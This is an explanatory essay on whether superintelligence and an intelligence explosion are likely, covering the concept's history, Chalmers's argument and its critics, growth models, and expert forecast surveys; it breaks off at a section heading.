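# Superintelligence as a speculative prospect: agnosticism, religious fervour and the priority of near-term AI risks

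## What is claimed, and what an agnostic leaves open

Superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. The definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the subject to a wide readership. Some engineers and philosophers expect such machines within years, and many of them fear that the machines would end human control of the planet. Others think the idea is a fantasy with religious roots. A quieter group, the agnostics, holds that the evidence does not settle the question. The disagreement matters because governments, funders and researchers have to divide their attention between this prospect and the harms AI systems already cause.

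### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), the more modest notion, is an AI system that matches humans across most intellectual tasks. In *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for the Sapience Project, a London think tank, Eden (2016) explains that experts wanted the term because the meaning of "artificial intelligence" kept changing. In the 1970s, chess and the quiz game Jeopardy! were considered too difficult for machines. After machines won at both, people applied the label to tasks that were still hard. The term AGI defines the goal by human performance instead.

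That only partly helps, because there is no agreed measure of intelligence that fits both people and machines. Eden points out that IQ tests leave out creative genius, strategic talent and social competence. In the handbook chapter *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Müller (2020) complains that Bostrom and the inventor Ray Kurzweil seem to rank all agents on a single scale of intelligence without discussing the notion at length. Writers therefore define AGI in different ways, and a predicted date for its arrival means little unless we know which tasks the machine must do and which humans it must match.

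An intelligence explosion, the supposed route from AGI to superintelligence, is a feedback loop in which AI systems design better AI systems, each faster than the last. Superintelligence could also arrive slowly, through decades of human research, so a person can expect superintelligence and still doubt that an intelligence explosion will happen.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) distinguished two forms of superintelligence. "Weak superhumanity" is a mind like ours that runs much faster, while "strong superhumanity" is a mind that thinks in ways that speed alone could not produce. He gave the example of a dog's mind running at enormous speed, which one would hardly expect to reach a human insight even after a thousand years of dog time. Computers already beat people at speed on many tasks, which is some evidence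 for the weak form but little for the strong one.

"Singularity" is the loosest word of the set. Eden had co-edited a volume of essays in which proponents and critics answered one another, and he concluded that all the careful accounts share three elements:

- **Acceleration.** Some quantity grows at a rising rate. Authors disagree about which: computations per dollar, economic output and the energy flowing through complex systems are among the candidates.
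- **Discontinuity.** Human history reaches a turning point past which ordinary foresight fails. The metaphor is the black hole, whose event horizon hides whatever lies inside from anyone outside.
- **Superintelligence.** Minds appear, whether machine or enhanced human, for which the usual measures of intelligence lose their meaning.

Separating the idea into these elements lets a critic say which one he rejects. According to Eden, the physicist Eric Chaisson accepts acceleration and even superintelligence but denies that there would be a break, because on a cosmic scale machine minds would be one more step in a long series of increasingly complex systems. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, came close to the same position in July 2026, though as a proponent. He announced that the singularity had arrived, but described it as part of one exponential curve with no decisive tipping point. By Eden's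 analysis, Altman's singularity therefore lacks an essential element, the break.

The analysis is also weakest on discontinuity. Eden allows the break to last from a few hours to several decades, and a break that takes decades is hard to tell from fast progress. The famous accounts by Kurzweil and Vinge both use the word "singularity", but they disagree about whether anyone can predict anything beyond it. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in 2007 that Kurzweil extends his growth curves past the point at which, on Vinge's view, all our models fail.

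Eden adds that the word covers two scenarios. In one, machines become superintelligent. In the other, known as intelligence amplification, humans do, through implants, biological enhancement or a close merger with computers. Vinge's four paths included both: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. He thought amplification was probably easier, because in humans evolution has already solved the hardest problems.

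Eden associates the machine scenario with dread and the human one with hope, and blames much of the confusion on commentators who mix up the two scenarios. This pairing is a little too neat, since Kurzweil's hopes involve machines as well as enhanced people, and Eden himself warns that posthumans might be as lethally indifferent to ordinary humans as any machine. Still, the distinction matters in reading older texts, because a cheerful forecast of "the singularity" may have nothing to do with the autonomous machines that worry people now.

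### A short history

People applied the word "singularity" to technological change before they linked it to superhuman intelligence. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about how such change seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Vinge, who quoted the passage, thought von Neumann was still thinking of normal progress, not superhuman intelligence.

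In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far surpass every human in every intellectual activity, including the design of machines. He coined the phrase "intelligence explosion" for what would follow. Good thought it more likely than not that people would build such a machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did.

Vinge joined the two ideas in a 1983 opinion piece for the magazine *Omni*, and developed them more fully in March 1993, in a paper for a symposium that a NASA research centre co-sponsored. In that paper he wrote that humanity would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He knew that enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so he gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005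 or after 2030. He based this period, which has not yet ended, largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware.

By Müller's account, Kurzweil used the hardware trend to predict that supercomputers would reach the computing capacity of the human brain by 2010, that people would upload their minds by 2030, and that the singularity would occur by 2045. His book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) made the idea popular. Müller thinks equating intelligence with processing power is an obvious weakness, but he agrees with Kurzweil that people tend to underestimate exponential growth.

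Bostrom's 2014 book shifted the emphasis from when superintelligence might arrive to the dangers it might pose. He argued that intelligence and morality are independent, so a very clever machine need not be kind, and he asked how humans could keep control of it. Much of today's discussion of existential risk from AI, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, goes back to that argument.

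The phrase "the rapture of the nerds" mocks people who expect superintelligence to save them. It compares their hope to the Rapture, the moment in some Protestant teaching when Christ takes the faithful up to heaven and leaves everybody else behind. The novelists Cory Doctorow and Charles Stross used the phrase as the title of a book. Doctorow writes in *Argosy Magazine (with Charlie Stross)*, a note on his website, that they took it from the Scottish novelist Ken MacLeod. The joke appears in MacLeod's *The Cassini Division* (1998) as "the Rapture for nerds", which Shalizi quotes in *The True Knowledge vs. the Rapture for Nerds*, an admiring review of the novel.

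In *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross* (2012), an online discussion between the two novelists and their readers, Stross wrote that MacLeod had picked up the phrase "rapture of the nerds" elsewhere, but he could not remember the original source. The 1998 appearance is therefore an early printed use, and who coined the phrase remains unknown. Critics have since used it as a dismissal, and Eden lists it among the jibes that make the debate look illegitimate. The two novelists were milder. Doctorow described their book as "measured ambivalence", and Stross called himself a sceptic, not a hater, and added that an actual rapture of the nerds would be "kind of cool".

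### Three kinds of agnosticism

Agnosticism about superintelligence is the view that present evidence justifies neither expecting it nor ruling it out. People can reach this view by doubting quite different things.

One doubt is whether building such a mind is **possible** at all. Vinge was confident, but he took this doubt seriously. He cited the philosopher John Searle and the physicist Roger Penrose, who had both argued against thinking machines, and described a 1992 workshop where participants debated the brain's raw computing power. Most thought computer hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. A minority conjectured that single neurons compute far more than scientists generally believed, so the computers of the day might have fallen short by a factor of ten billion. Vinge conceded that if the minority was right, there might never be a Singularity.

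Another doubt concerns **timing**. Eden accepts from Bostrom's work that there is reason to think the gap between humans and a superintelligence would be far larger than the one between apes and humans, so he does not seem to question that such a mind could exist. But he finds it "entirely unclear" how much more intelligent artificial agents will become in the near future, and says that without further research people can only guess whether to expect no significant advance or an overwhelming one. He wrote in 2016, before ChatGPT and its successors, so his statement illustrates the position well but does not assess the evidence available in 2026.

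The most radical doubt is whether anyone can assign a probability to superintelligence. The agnostic thinks a figure such as "30% by 2040" is only a guess made to look precise. Insurers can estimate the risk of a house fire because many houses have burned. No superintelligence has ever arrived, or failed to arrive on a known schedule, so the agnostic sees no record from which to estimate a probability.

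A person can hold any of these without the others. Vinge doubted the possibility but still gave a date. He wrote that maybe the Singularity "won't happen at all", but that if it can happen it will, probably by 2030. A forecaster might be sure that machines can surpass us and willing to assign probabilities, but have so little idea when it will happen that she spreads them evenly over the years from 2030 to 2150. Perhaps the most common case outside academic circles is someone who firmly expects superintelligence within a few decades but thinks that any percentage would be invented.

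The same news therefore need not change every agnostic's view. A run of impressive new AI systems gives an agnostic about timing a good reason to move her estimated dates earlier. It may not change the view of an agnostic about probability, if he thinks nobody knows how to derive a probability from test results.

### Why suspended judgment is not a credence of 50%

A credence is a degree of confidence in a claim, expressed as a number between 0 and 1. It is tempting to translate "I have no idea" as 0.5, or 50%, and the translation is wrong. Suppose that a woman has no idea whether superintelligence will exist by 2050, and reports a credence of 50%. Asked about 2040, she has no idea either, and reports 50% again. Since arrival by 2050 includes arrival by 2040, the chance that it comes between the two dates is the difference between her answers:

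P(by 2050) − P(by 2040) = 0.5 − 0.5 = 0

If an agnostic gives superintelligence a 50% chance of arriving before 2040 and the same chance of arriving before 2050, she is committed to certainty that it will not first arrive in the 2040s. Her ignorance gives her no reason to believe that. A credence of 50% is a substantive opinion, and she needs reasons for it like anybody else.

Someone who suspends judgment can decline to give a number, or can give an imprecise probability, which is a range of credences used when the evidence does not justify a single one. A range and a single credence can lead to different bets. Given a ticket that pays $100 if superintelligence exists by 2050, a person with a credence of exactly 50% should buy it at any price below $50 and sell it at any price above. On one standard treatment, a person whose range runs from 10% to 80% should buy below $10 and sell above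 $80, but may do neither at prices in between.

A disbeliever has a low credence that superintelligence will come, say 1%, and would readily sell that ticket for $5. A credence that low needs evidence too, such as a known obstacle or a long record of failed forecasts. Someone with no view also doesn't believe that superintelligence will come, but a disbeliever believes that it won't.

Believers and disbelievers are right to object that suspending judgment makes it harder to decide what to do. A wide range of estimates is compatible with many different choices, and a minister who has to sign a research budget this year cannot avoid making one. The agnostic therefore needs a rule for acting without a precise estimate.

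### The range of stances

The table names one person for each main stance. Kurzweil is hopeful, Vinge is fearful, Eden is agnostic, and Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, is doubtful. Eden cites Allen's 2011 article "The Singularity Isn't Near" for the view that AI had made no real breakthroughs.

| Stance | Holder | Dated statement |
|---|---|---|
| Expects it and welcomes it | Ray Kurzweil | 2005: the singularity will occur by 2045 (a date he repeated in 2024) |
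| Expects it and fears it | Vernor Vinge | 1993: superhuman intelligence probably by 2030, with human extinction as one possible result (Vinge) |
| Agnostic | Amnon Eden | 2016: "entirely unclear" how far machine intelligence will rise in the near future (Eden) |
| Doubts it | Paul Allen | 2011: AI systems have remained narrow, rigid and brittle (as Eden reports him) |

Real people do not fit well into such rows. Vinge spoke of his "rampant technological optimism" and admitted in the same sentence that he would sometimes rather watch these events from a thousand years away than from twenty. Müller observes that those who stress the benefits and those who stress the risks are all technophiles who expect rapid and broadly welcome change and sympathise with the idea of humans surviving in some other physical form. The two groups therefore have more in common with each other than either has with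 Allen.

Someone can also doubt that the singularity will happen and still take the risk seriously. Müller argues that people who find the case against the singularity convincing could be wrong, and that the stakes are high enough to justify discussing the risk even if its probability is very low.

### Two senses of "near-term"

People who want less attention for superintelligence usually want more for "near-term" risks. Müller's chapter covers many of them: surveillance, manipulation, biased judgments, and automated decisions that the people affected cannot understand or challenge. He says opponents of the singularity debate want an ethics of the "small" problems that occur with actual AI, and less of the "big ethics" of existential risk.

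"Near-term" can mean that a harm will come soon, or that it is well evidenced because it is happening now or closely resembles something that is. For a long time the two went together, so nobody had to choose between them. Eden cites a 2015 study by Katja Grace, who compared worries about AI with those at the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on safety guidelines for experiments with recombinant DNA. The main difference she found was timing. The DNA risks had seemed "overwhelmingly immediate", whereas human-level AI was expected in 2015 to be at least fifteen years off.

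Fifteen years from 2015 is 2030, so a risk that counted as distant in that comparison may now, on the same expectation, be four years away. The passing of time alone has not made it better evidenced. A risk can also be distant and very well evidenced, as the rise in sea level by 2100 is.

Much of the disagreement over priorities arises because "near-term" can mean either "soon" or "well evidenced". People who use the word differently can both accept the rule "Deal with near-term risks first". Someone who means "soon" and expects superintelligence in 2029 puts it at the top of the list, because little time remains to prepare. Someone who means "well evidenced" leaves it off and lists biased or opaque decision systems instead, because these harm identifiable people today and a regulator can check whether a remedy works. The two can argue for hours, one about dates and the other about proof,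 without noticing that they interpret the rule differently.

Defining near-term AI risk by kind of system avoids the confusion. The term then covers harm that AI systems in use now, or their close successors, cause or could cause without being superintelligent, whatever the year. On that definition, nobody can dismiss superintelligence merely by calling it far away or promote it merely by calling it close. Critics have to explain why weaker evidence should count for less even when the possible loss is enormous, and believers have to explain why a forecast deserves a share of the money and attention that would otherwise go to people whom existing systems are already harming.

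## Philosophical arguments for and against a singularity

The oldest argument for expecting a superintelligence rests on reasoning alone, since nobody has observed one. In Good's version, a machine that is better than people at designing machines can build one better than itself, and its successor can do the same. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) restated this informal argument as a list of premises so that opponents could see exactly what they would have to deny.

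### Good's argument as a list of premises

Chalmers needs three premises:

1. Before long, there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. If there is human-level AI, there will soon afterwards be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
3. If there is AI more intelligent than any human, there will soon afterwards be superintelligence.

Each premise carries the qualification "absent defeaters", and together they entail that superintelligence will exist before too long, again absent defeaters. Superintelligence must be at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, though Chalmers thinks "within years" would also be reasonable for the later steps.

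A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. A nuclear war, a ban on the research or a general loss of interest could each be a defeater. Inability does not count, because if nobody can build a machine more intelligent than a human, the second premise is false. Without this restriction, the argument would show only that superintelligence will come unless something stops it.

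Prinz (2012) points out that the likelihood of superintelligence depends on the likelihood of defeaters, and the argument includes no estimate of that. Chalmers thinks the most likely defeaters are motivational: people, or the machines themselves, may not want to build successors. When he discussed this at the US military academy at West Point, the cadets and staff agreed that their government would not stop the research, because a foreign power might then succeed first.

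Chalmers put a number only on the arrival of human-level AI. His credence that it would exist before 2100 was "somewhere over one-half", though he would have been surprised to see it within three decades, or before about 2040. He said only that we should take the hypothesis as a whole very seriously. His restraint about the whole argument makes sense, because a reader can think each premise is probably true and still think the conclusion is probably false. If she gives the first premise 60% and each of the other two 80%, her credence in the conclusion is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 38%, and she still has to subtract something for defeaters.

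### What each premise needs

The first premise requires that people can reproduce human intelligence artificially. Chalmers gives two reasons to think they can. The brain appears to be a machine, so a detailed enough simulation of it should behave as a brain does. Evolution also produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster.

Penrose and the philosopher J. R. Lucas deny that any computer program could match human thought. Chalmers replies that the argument for a singularity does not require an ordinary computer. If the brain relies on unusual quantum processes, as Penrose believes, engineers could in principle build a device that uses them too. Searle objects that a perfect simulation of a brain might still have no mind. Chalmers sets this aside by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone, since a machine with superintelligent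 outputs would transform the world whether or not it was conscious. A critic could still hold that something nonphysical steers the brain and that nobody can copy it. Chalmers sees little evidence for this but does not regard the matter as settled.

The second premise requires a method of making AI that engineers can keep improving. Having children is known to produce human-level intelligence, but Chalmers notes that getting better at reproduction would not produce geniuses. Brain simulation has a similar limit, because a more accurate copy of a human brain would still have only human-level intelligence. It best supports the first premise but gives little direct support to the second, so Chalmers has to add that simulated brains would help researchers find a better method. Machine learning looks more promising here, since researchers can improve the algorithm and extend the training.

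The argument depends mostly on its third premise, which in turn depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. The thesis is that a machine that is more intelligent by some percentage is also better, by a similar percentage, at designing intelligent machines. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the one before, then after 49 generations the machines are more than a hundred times as intelligent as at the start. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the machines never become more than about 21% more intelligent than at the start, however many generations follow.

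All three premises also assume that we can rank minds by intelligence, which Müller complained that Bostrom and Kurzweil take for granted. Massimo Pigliucci, a philosopher who heard Chalmers present the argument in a talk, objected on the website of the IEET, a technology think tank, that Chalmers refused to define his levels of intelligence. Chalmers's paper does define them, and he then shows that he can do without the word "intelligence". He needs a self-improving ability such as programming, where a better programmer can write a program that programs better still. He also needs a link between that ability and others that people care about, such as doing science or waging war, and he calls the strength of this link an open question. If programming skill increased far more than other abilities, the result would be an extraordinary programmer but not a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

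### Why the returns to intelligence decide the outcome

A simple equation shows how much hangs on the third premise:

dI/dt = cI^k

Here, I is the intelligence of the best machine, c sets the starting pace of improvement, and the exponent k measures the returns to intelligence. A machine that is twice as intelligent improves about 1.4 times as fast when k = 0.5, twice as fast when k = 1, and about 2.8 times as fast when k = 1.5. Every case in the table starts at I = 1, with c = 0.1 a year.

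| Returns to intelligence | Year 5 | Year 10 | Year 19 | Year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4 |
| k = 1 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 6.7 | 7.4 |
| k = 1.5 | 1.8 | 4 | 400 | infinite |

The model is only an illustration, because there is no unit of intelligence and the values of c and k are arbitrary. But it shows a gap in Good's argument. A more intelligent designer should improve machines faster than a less intelligent one, which makes it plausible that k is greater than zero, but Good gives no reason to think k is above 1 rather than below it. The proportionality thesis, with generations of equal length, corresponds to k = 1, which gives growth like compound interest. The value of k depends on how hard the remaining engineering problems turn out to be, so it cannot be determined by argument alone.

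Observing the early years would not settle the question either. After five years the three cases are between 1.6 and 1.8, so an observer with a rough measure of intelligence could not tell the slow case from the explosive one.

The infinite value in the last column should not be taken literally. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, starts from the same equation and traces the infinity to its treatment of improvement as continuous. AI systems actually improve in steps, as somebody designs a successor, trains it and puts it to work. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time. If every round takes at least, say, a week, only finitely many fit into any finite period. Each round adds a finite amount, so intelligence stays finite however large the gains are. It can reach infinity by a fixed date only if the rounds shrink towards zero quickly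 enough for infinitely many to fit in. In 1985 the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff imagined such a case, in which machines double their own speed in two years, then in one year, then in six months, and so on, completing infinitely many doublings within four years.

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that anyone could make generation times arbitrarily short. This only partly helps the sceptics, because growth in steps can still outrun any exponential. If each yearly round adds the square of the current level, a system that starts at 1 goes to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, and passes three million in the fifth year. Ord also doubts that anyone in the field expects an infinite quantity. They expect the curve to flatten somewhere, as growth curves do. The world would stay familiar if the ceiling were 20% above the best human minds, but not if it were a million times higher. The equation has no ceiling, so nobody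 can use it to predict where growth would flatten.

### Thorstad's doubts about growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, David Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent notion and that machines may come close to the human level. But he argues that no one has given good reason to expect intelligence to keep growing fast through several orders of magnitude. Rapid growth usually slows. For example, a 1960 model projected that the human population would become infinite by 2026, but in 2019 the United Nations projected that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

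Theodore Modis has been making a similar argument for longer. According to *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), his measurements of complexity supplied much of the data in Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, but he argues that everything exposed to competition meets natural limits or diminishing returns.

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty drugs approved in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount led to fewer than one. Computer chips doubled in capacity about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but the research effort that went into each doubling rose eighteenfold over that period.

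The chip figures also support the case for a singularity. Doubling every two years for 43 years multiplies capacity by more than a million, while the effort needed per doubling rose only eighteenfold. Better chips do not automatically increase the number of human researchers, but if programs running on those chips had been able to do the research, the workforce could have grown far faster than the effort needed per doubling.

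Economic models make this precise. In the version that Ord sets out, with the amount of hardware held fixed, the exponent is

k = 1 + λ − β

where λ measures how well extra researchers add up (it is 1 if twice as many do twice as much, and less if they duplicate each other's work) and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Growth is faster than exponential whenever λ is larger than β. Thorstad's examples show that β is above zero, and he admits that many models of explosive growth already allow for that. They do not show that β is larger than λ. Ord adds a caution for believers, though: the quantity growing in this model is the efficiency of AI labour, not its intelligence, so he calls the result a labour explosion.

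Nobody knows what λ would be for machines. *Rebooting the singularity*, by Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought and a co-author, replied to Thorstad and other sceptics. In an online discussion of the paper, the co-author suggested that copies of a talented researcher, Ava, might be more useful than the same number of new recruits, because a company that keeps hiring has to accept weaker and weaker candidates. A critic answered that a firm staffed entirely by Avas would share all her blind spots, and that science advances through disagreement between different people. He thought the copies would add up well only in small numbers. If he is right, λ would fall as the workforce grew, and an explosion could start but not last.

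Thorstad's point about bottlenecks is harder to answer. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process as much as they like but cannot speed up the rest, the whole gets at most ten times faster. Better hardware also requires mines, factories and power plants, and neither better chip designs nor extra researchers remove the delays in building them. In Ord's terms, a bottleneck sets a minimum generation time, which is enough to rule out an infinite result.

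Thorstad argues against the view that machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. One can agree with him and still expect several years of alarmingly fast progress. If research ran ten times faster, a decade of progress would fit into a year. *Rebooting the singularity* therefore separates a weak version of the singularity hypothesis from a strong one, and claims that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety and is supported by much stronger arguments.

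Thorstad also objects that exponential increases in computing power have produced only linear gains in performance, for example in chess ratings and weather prediction. The chess example is weaker than it looks because the rating scale is logarithmic. Every 400 points multiply a player's expected odds by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Chalmers had already conceded in 2010 that if his argument works on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on a rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. Because the choice of scale can make exponential growth look linear, neither side can prove much from the shape of a curve until it has shown that its scale measures something that matters.

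Thorstad is more convincing when he examines the positive evidence. Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis with one historical comparison: Alan Turing was only somewhat better at design than an average person, but he produced a computer where an average person would have produced nothing. Thorstad replies that this example comes from a single moment, at the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. It also confuses intelligence with skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries were surely more intelligent but could not have done his work.

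Bostrom's 2014 book gives a more elaborate model, in which the rate of improvement equals the design effort applied divided by the difficulty of further progress. If effort rises in step with the machine's intelligence and difficulty stays constant, growth is only exponential. Bostrom gets an explosion by assuming that difficulty falls as intelligence rises, which amounts to k = 2 in the equation above. He supports this assumption with the history of computing, in which capacity seemed to double every eighteen months on roughly constant effort. Thorstad objects that the effort was not constant, as the eighteenfold rise shows, and that doubling a chip's capacity does not double a machine's intelligence. Both objections look right, so Bostrom's assumption of falling difficulty lacks the support he claimed for it.

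None of this shows that k is below 1. Thorstad calls the hypothesis an extraordinary claim and recommends a low credence until somebody produces extraordinary evidence. An agnostic can accept nearly every step of his argument without accepting that recommendation, because it depends on how implausible the claim seemed before anyone looked at the evidence, and people disagree about that. The estimates so far do not settle the question. *Rebooting the singularity* draws on an estimate of the returns to software research with a 90% interval of 0.82 to 2.42, where 1 again separates slowing from accelerating growth. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that AI researchers remain divided on whether an intelligence explosion is possible.

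### Floridi's two churches

Some philosophers reject both sides of the debate. *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L* (Luciano Floridi, 2015) describes it as a dispute between two churches. Singularitarians hold that superintelligence is likely in the foreseeable future, that it may come to dominate humanity, and that people alive today have a duty to prevent it or make it benign. "AItheists" hold that computers only manipulate symbols and therefore cannot think, so there is nothing to worry about. Floridi says both are mistaken. In a shorter essay, *Should we be afraid of AI?*, he recommends the "boring middle", where he thinks good philosophy almost always lies.

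Floridi objects that the Singularitarians treat a bare possibility as a reason for concern. It is logically possible that an unknown relative has just left you ten million dollars, but you would be foolish to spend the money. He also mocks their growth curves with a joke from *The Economist*. American turkeys have more than doubled in weight since 1929, and if that trend continued, they would be as big as humans in 150 years and dwarf the planet within 6,000. He faults the AItheists for concluding that because machines do not think, they raise no serious questions. Digital technology has changed privacy, warfare and political power without any machine understanding anything.

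Floridi is better described as a disbeliever in superintelligence than as an agnostic. He writes that true AI is "not logically impossible but it is utterly implausible", and that any concern about superintelligence is laughable. He rejects the AItheists' proof of impossibility but still rules superintelligence out for every practical purpose. His middle position is on a separate question, how much existing technology matters if machines cannot think.

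Floridi's reason supports agnosticism better than it supports his own conclusion. He says that we have no idea how to begin engineering true AI, partly because we understand so little about our own brains. Chalmers had said much the same five years earlier, writing that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms, yet he still thought human-level AI more likely than not by 2100. Not knowing how to build something is a good reason not to expect it next year, but a much weaker reason not to expect it within eighty years. Evolution produced intelligence without understanding it, and a learning algorithm might do so too. Floridi was also writing before today's large language models, so his claim that nobody knows how to begin is the part of his case most open to challenge from later evidence.

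### Is the belief held on faith?

Floridi calls Singularitarianism irrefutable, "like all views based on faith". *Belief in The Singularity Is Fideistic* (2012), by Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello, makes the charge more carefully. A fideist holds a belief on faith and not on argument. The paper, a chapter in the volume Eden co-edited, compares belief in the Singularity with belief in miracles and concludes that belief in the Singularity has neither a sound philosophical argument nor adequate empirical evidence behind it. This does not rule out a Singularity, since a belief held on faith can turn out to be true.

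The charge of religious fervour does not fit everyone who expects superintelligence. Chalmers states his premises, gives reasons for each, and lists the ways in which each could be false. A critic may find the reasons weak, but Chalmers is still making an argument, and he asks only that people take its conclusion seriously. The charge has more force against someone who relies on the same premises to claim certainty or name a year. Thorstad finds an example in Bostrom's book, where two of the five reasons for expecting easy progress amount to the hope that a clever software insight, or a switch to more general reasoning, will bring a sudden leap, with no evidence given for either.

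In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) looked for this kind of unsupported assumption in a much larger body of writing, the peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. On 27 September 2024 they searched two databases, Scopus and Web of Science, for papers that mention AI together with phrases such as "existential risk" or "human extinction", or that use phrases such as "rogue AI". They found 233 entries. Removing duplicates left 188, reading the abstracts reduced these to 110, and closer reading left 81. At least two of the three authors read each paper and coded it on a common sheet.

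The reviewers found several assumptions that the papers rarely defend. Many writers define dangerous AI by mental states such as consciousness or self-awareness and then presume that better algorithms will produce those states, although philosophers of mind have disputed this for decades. Others calculate dates and probabilities for unprecedented events, which in the reviewers' view makes guesses look precise. Most strikingly, almost none of the papers discusses the chips, investment, data and political circumstances on which AI development depends. Thorstad's paper, one of the 81, is among the few exceptions.

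Bareis and colleagues' choice of papers limits what these findings can show. They left out blogs, books and commentaries, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, although they note that such sources dominate the debate. If the best arguments appeared there, the review would have missed them. The search also predates two further years of publications. The reviewers had to judge for themselves which assumptions were plausible. They describe how common each one is mostly with phrases such as "a considerable proportion", so readers cannot easily tell whether a fault affects fifteen papers or fifty.

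An assumption that a paper fails to defend may still be true, or the argument may not need it. The reviewers are right that nobody has shown how consciousness would emerge from better algorithms, but this hardly matters for Chalmers, because he measures intelligence by behaviour. Their complaint about material conditions does affect his argument, since he spends only a few sentences on energy and money before concluding that there will probably be enough of both for many generations of machines.

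## Expert forecasts and the worth of probabilities

Argument alone cannot determine the returns to intelligence, so many people turn to expert opinion. Researchers collect it by emailing a questionnaire to thousands of AI scientists, surveying a standing panel repeatedly, or paying forecasters to debate one another and then revise their answers. The results usually reach the public as a date for AGI or as a P(doom), a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe.

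### What experts expect now

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The institute questioned a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, along with "superforecasters", people who did unusually well in earlier forecasting contests. The institute defined AGI as a system on sale that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

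The institute asked how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. The median expert said 80%. If it does happen, the median expert expects it in 2050. A headline such as "Experts expect AGI by 2050" drops the "if". The two answers together imply

0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

or about a 40% chance by 2050. The panel's other dates imply about 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. These products are approximate, since multiplying two medians does not give exactly what the median panellist would have said. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

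The panel's question closest to a singularity was about how important AI would be by 2040. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that AI would be a "technology of the century", like electricity, and an 11% chance that it would reach the top of the scale, comparable to the rise of humans. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) noted in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, an earlier report on the same panel, that the vast majority of forecasts fell far short of the imminent superintelligence that the heads of AI companies have warned about. About half of the variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

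Another large survey comes from AI Impacts, a project that has questioned AI researchers since 2016. It collected its latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake.

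These researchers put the chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2042 at 50%. The term means that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. They also estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%.

Neither survey covers when superintelligence will arrive. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, came closer with a poll in 2012 and 2013. They invited 549 people from four groups, and 170 replied. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that by 2040 machines could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Assuming that such machines would exist at some point, respondents gave a median probability of 10% that machines would greatly surpass every human in most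 professions within two years after that, and 75% within thirty. The median for thirty years was 90% among respondents from AGI conferences, but 50% among those from a list of the hundred most cited AI authors. Experts who agree on a date for AGI may therefore still disagree about how soon superintelligence would follow.

Much bolder forecasts have appeared since these surveys. The bibliography of *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) lists a November 2026 update from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". In the same month, the Swedish news service Omni reported in *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* that a newspaper had asked 50 Nordic researchers about the risk of extinction, or a comparable loss of control, before 2050. Three mathematics professors put the risk between 60%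 and 80%. Others thought it low and the evidence for it very weak, and some said that nobody knows enough to estimate it.

### Four kinds of 10%

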